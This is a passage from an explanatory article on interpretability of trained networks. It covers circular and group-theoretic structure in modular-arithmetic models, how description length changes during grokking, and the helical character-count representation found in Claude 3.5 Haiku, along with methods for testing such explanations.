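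$$C(Z)=\frac{K(Z)}{K(Z\mid W)}.$$

If describing the whole takes a million bits, but only 50,000 once the symbols are known, the score is 20. A high score means a simple rule turns reusable symbols into a rich representation. But W is whatever set of symbols gives the best compression, and these need not match anything a person would recognise. As with exclusive-or and parity, a description may be short only for someone who already has the right vocabulary.

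A short description can also leave the reader with too much work. AlphaZero's training program is a short description of the trained network, but it reveals nothing specific about the weights until someone runs it. Named concepts avoid repetition, but they slowed the readers Lage and colleagues tested. An explanation written for people may therefore need to be longer than the shortest accurate one.

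## Symmetric and geometric structure found inside trained networks

Researchers sometimes find a pattern that makes the explanation of a network shorter and easier to follow. In small networks that add numbers modulo a prime, the pattern comes from a symmetry of the task. In a language model that tracks the length of a line of text, the pattern is a curve.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In addition modulo 113, the numbers form a cycle in which 0 follows 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The task has an exact symmetry, in that raising either input by 1 raises the answer by 1. Any function f with this symmetry satisfies f(a, b) = f(0, 0) + a + b (mod 113), so one correct answer determines the answers to the other 12,768 pairs.

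A circle has the same symmetry. Place the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P, P is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. A network can store each point as a cosine and a sine, and combine them with two trigonometric identities:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb.$$

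A third identity gives a score for each candidate answer c:

$$\cos w(a+b-c)=\cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc.$$

This score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1. Each step round the circle is 51.4°, so 5 sits at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 sits at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The first two identities give

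$$(-0.22)(-0.90)-(-0.97)(-0.43)\approx-0.22,$$
$$(-0.97)(-0.90)+(-0.22)(-0.43)\approx 0.97.$$

These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9°, which is two steps round the circle, so the answer is 2.

| Candidate answer | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

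The second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives a lead of only 0.0015, which a little noise would erase.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method inside a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 parameters. The network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the runner-up 2.6. Specifying the five frequencies takes only about 22 bits, although a full description of the weights would also need the strength and phase of each unit.

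The researchers tested the explanation by deleting parts of the network's activity. Ten directions in the hidden layer carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing only them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. This is strong evidence, because the network worked better without the activity that the explanation leaves out. The explanation fit single units less closely. One frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in only 433 of the 512 hidden units.

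### The Clock and the Pizza

The method that Nanda and colleagues found multiplies a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other, which a transformer can do with its attention layer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. To see what happens when a network can't use attention this way, they trained networks to add modulo 59 and replaced attention with a fixed average in some of them.

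Those networks also placed the numbers on circles, but seemed to use another method, the Pizza, which averages the two points and then doubles the angle of the midpoint. For 5 and 4 modulo 7, the midpoint is at 231.4°, and doubling that angle gives 102.9° again. The midpoint is closer to the centre when the two points are farther apart. Its distance from the centre is 0.90 of the radius for 5 and 4, but only 0.22 for 6 and 3, which also add up to 2 modulo 7. Unlike a Clock network, a Pizza network should therefore give weaker outputs when its inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle.

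As predicted, the outputs of a network with fixed attention depended on the distance between the inputs. When the researchers isolated each of the network's circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. The outputs of a standard transformer depended much less on the distance between the inputs.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. They grouped hidden units by frequency and studied each group as a whole, including groups from Zhong and colleagues' published networks. In both kinds of network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group's inputs, and the points formed the same disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't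 arise naturally. They found a different shape, the surface of a doughnut, only in networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of added or averaged.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes the two kinds of network as doing the same thing at a more abstract level. In both, each group of units narrows the answer down to roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several groups together leave only one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

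Whether the two networks implement one algorithm or two therefore depends partly on the level of description. A single account of their shared geometry is shorter than two separate accounts, but it doesn't by itself explain why the networks' outputs depend so differently on the distance between the inputs.

### Products in other groups

The numbers modulo 113 form a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, and a network can learn to predict the result of doing two rearrangements in a row. For such groups, an irreducible representation takes the place of a frequency. It assigns a matrix to every member of the group so that multiplying the matrices of two members gives the matrix of their combination, and it can't be split into smaller representations.

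*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks trained on this task multiply such matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and found no sign of this, except in a one-dimensional representation that records only whether a rearrangement is odd or even. Instead, they found units that responded to cosets, which are sets such as "all rearrangements that move object 1 to position 5". Knowing which of the 25 sets of this kind a rearrangement belongs to is enough to identify it. Their account implied that each unit would work better if it responded equally to positive and negative inputs. When they made that change without retraining, the loss fell.

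Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier studies had described real properties of individual units but had not fully explained how the units combine. In modular addition with inputs a and b, the score of a candidate answer c depends only on a + b − c. Wu and colleagues found that, similarly, for a group operation with inputs x and y, the score of a candidate z depends almost entirely on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z is the correct product. The network has therefore learned a symmetry in each of its inputs that its designers did not build in.

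They then required each explanation to guarantee the network's accuracy, in three steps.

1. Build an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation says. If it has the symmetry, testing one pair of inputs is enough to settle all 14,400.
2. Calculate how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
3. Count the inputs on which this difference is smaller than the correct answer's lead. The real network must be right on all of them.

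The new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to test every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, but many of those did depart from the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the required units. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. That doesn't prove it wrong, because the calculation may have been too pessimistic about details that the explanation doesn't specify.

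Networks also learn one representation of this group far more often than another. Matrix size does not explain this, since both use matrices of the same size. The new explanation does, because the smallest complete circuit takes 25 units for the more common representation and 100 for the other.

A later theorem explains why individual units are so tidy. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for every finite group, each hidden unit settles on a single irreducible representation under idealised training, together with its mirror image where the two differ. The theorem covers two-layer networks that square their units' inputs and train on the complete table of products. Since this leaves no products to test, the theorem can't explain generalisation. The representations a network ends up using still depend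 on its random starting weights, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers find out which ones only after training.

### Complexity during grokking

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied is also a standard example of grokking. It soon fitted the 30% of pairs it was trained on, but it did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data. Because the researchers knew which five frequencies the finished network used, they could measure how much each version saved during training relied on those frequencies.

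Training had three phases. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the circles and the trigonometric mechanism gradually formed, while performance on new pairs barely changed. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and performance on new pairs suddenly improved. But the method needs the finished network, so it can't predict when the improvement will come.

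One explanation for grokking is that a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours whichever produces equally strong outputs with smaller weights. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too few examples.

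Grokking doesn't require circuits. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced it in linear regression by using two training points, three irrelevant features and starting weights that favoured those features. They also found it in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions. In both cases, it disappeared when they removed the penalty on complexity. But a penalty on the size of the weights can't fully explain grokking, since Jeffares and colleagues reproduced an example in which the weights grow.

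In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues measured description length directly. They simplified each saved network by rounding its weights and replacing its weight matrices with approximations with fewer independent directions. They searched for the simplification that gave the smallest compressed file while changing the training loss by less than a set amount.

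The compressed size rose while the networks memorised their examples and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without a penalty on complexity stayed near their peak compressed size and never generalised. The pattern held for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, and for several limits on how much simplifying the weights could change the loss. When the weights were compressed without being simplified first, the size stayed almost constant, because noise from the random initialisation and from training took up most of the file.

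These results fit the idea that generalising means finding a shorter description. However, the main results come from networks trained with a penalty on the number of independent directions in their weights. The compression method works partly by exploiting a low number of such directions, so the penalty itself may explain some of the fall in compressed size. The compressed sizes were also still too large for the description-length bound to guarantee anything about performance on new data.

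Bakhtiarifard and colleagues saw no initial rise when they applied their complexity estimate, QuBD, to a network that groks arithmetic modulo 97. The estimate stayed high while the network did badly on new examples, then fell once the loss on those examples had reached zero, and it kept falling. As with the Pythia models, the results probably differ because QuBD measures regularity in the weights themselves, while the other method keeps only the detail needed for the network's performance. The late fall also suggests that the weights can keep becoming more regular after the network has generalised, so this kind of regularity may be partly a result of generalising and not its cause.

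| Measure | After memorising | After generalising |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 227,000 | About 227,000 |
| Frequencies in use | Spread out, with the final five not yet in use | 5 of 56 |
| Symmetry (raising an input by 1 raises the answer by 1) | Fails for most pairs | Holds for nearly all pairs |
| Sum of squared weights | Higher | Lower |
| Compressed size after simplifying (DeMoss and colleagues) | At its peak | Much lower |
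| Compressed size of the raw weights (DeMoss and colleagues) | Almost the same as after generalising | Almost the same as after memorising |
| QuBD, modulo 97 (Bakhtiarifard and colleagues) | High | Lower and still falling |

The first four rows describe the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. DeMoss and colleagues used a network of the same dimensions for addition. The parameter count is fixed, so it can't be used to measure the change. The symmetry of the answers changes completely, but it doesn't help predict or explain generalisation here, because a function with this symmetry that gets even one pair right gets every pair right. The number of frequencies is the most useful measure for understanding the network, but it only makes sense for a task of this kind. Compressed size applies more widely, but it doesn't show what the network has learned.

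### Counting characters in a line

Modular addition is an artificial task with a known solution. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, where they work. They studied how it places line breaks in fixed-width text. If the limit is 50 characters and a line already has 42, adding a space and "tin" brings it to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" brings it to 51, which does not. The model receives only tokens, not the layout, so it has to compute the length of the line so far, the width limit and the length of the next word.

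The researchers began with a dictionary of 10 million features, produced by a method related to sparse autoencoders. Ten of these features tracked the number of characters in the current line. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges overlapped, so two features were active for most character counts, and the ranges were wider at higher counts.

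The overlap suggested that the features were points along a continuous curve. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. The averages formed a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three directions. The ten features lie along this curve, and blending neighbouring features approximately reproduces the curve.

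Gurnee and colleagues think a curve is a good compromise for representing counts. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take up a lot of the model's space, while putting them all on a straight line would make nearby counts hard to tell apart. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct and takes up much less space than separate directions.

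The curve also makes the next steps easier to describe. The width limit has its own curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a particular offset, and they respond strongly when the line is that many characters from its limit. Together, several heads with different offsets estimate the space left. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

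Three kinds of test support this account. Removing the directions that contain the curve greatly increased the model's errors when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. When the researchers replaced the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for another count, the model changed its decision about the line break, even when they changed only the six directions. They also found "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt particular attention heads and make the model misjudge its position in the line. The replacement test is the most convincing because it changed the count the model used without changing the text.

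The ten-feature description is also true, and it is sparse, since only about two of the features are active at a time. But Gurnee and colleagues argue that such descriptions carry a "complexity tax" because they split one object into many pieces and interactions. If the width limit were also described with ten features, for example, a reader might have to check 100 pairs of features to see how the model compares the two numbers, whereas in the description that uses curves, each attention head performs one rotation.

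However, the curve doesn't completely replace the features. The researchers used the features to find it. An earlier attempt without them had made little progress because the researchers were looking for quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly. The geometric analysis also takes researchers a lot of time.

### When a neat explanation is wrong

In both cases, the researchers knew roughly what structure to look for. Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into frequencies, is the standard tool for cyclic groups. For rearrangements of five objects, Stander and colleagues could check every hidden unit against all 156 subgroups. Gurnee and colleagues could sort the model's activity by a number they could calculate from the text. Most of what a language model does has no exact symmetry, and nobody has a scale for concepts such as irony or legal relevance.

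Knowing the symmetry can also lead researchers to study mainly the networks that display it. Zhong and colleagues found that, by a strict test, only 34% of their one-layer transformers placed numbers on circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left most of these networks unexplained.

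A linear formula predicts the character count from the activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an R² of 0.985, but the variation it doesn't capture also depends on the count. A researcher who looked only at the R² could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model stores the count along a straight line.

The errors of a good explanation should look like noise. When Zhong and colleagues applied the Clock formula to a network with fixed attention, the errors depended on the distance between the inputs, which suggested the Pizza algorithm. Another good test is to delete everything that an explanation treats as irrelevant, because the network will perform worse if the explanation has missed something important. Changing the parts it treats as important is a weaker test. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the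 results still went in the same direction as the originals.

Explanations of a network are hardest to check for rare behaviour. An explanation could account for 99% of the variation in a network's outputs and still miss a separate mechanism that matters for one input in a thousand. For modular addition, researchers can run all 12,769 pairs of numbers and see where the explanation fails. They can't run every possible text through a language model, so to test an explanation of how it breaks lines, they have to search for texts where it breaks a line at a place the explanation doesn't predict.
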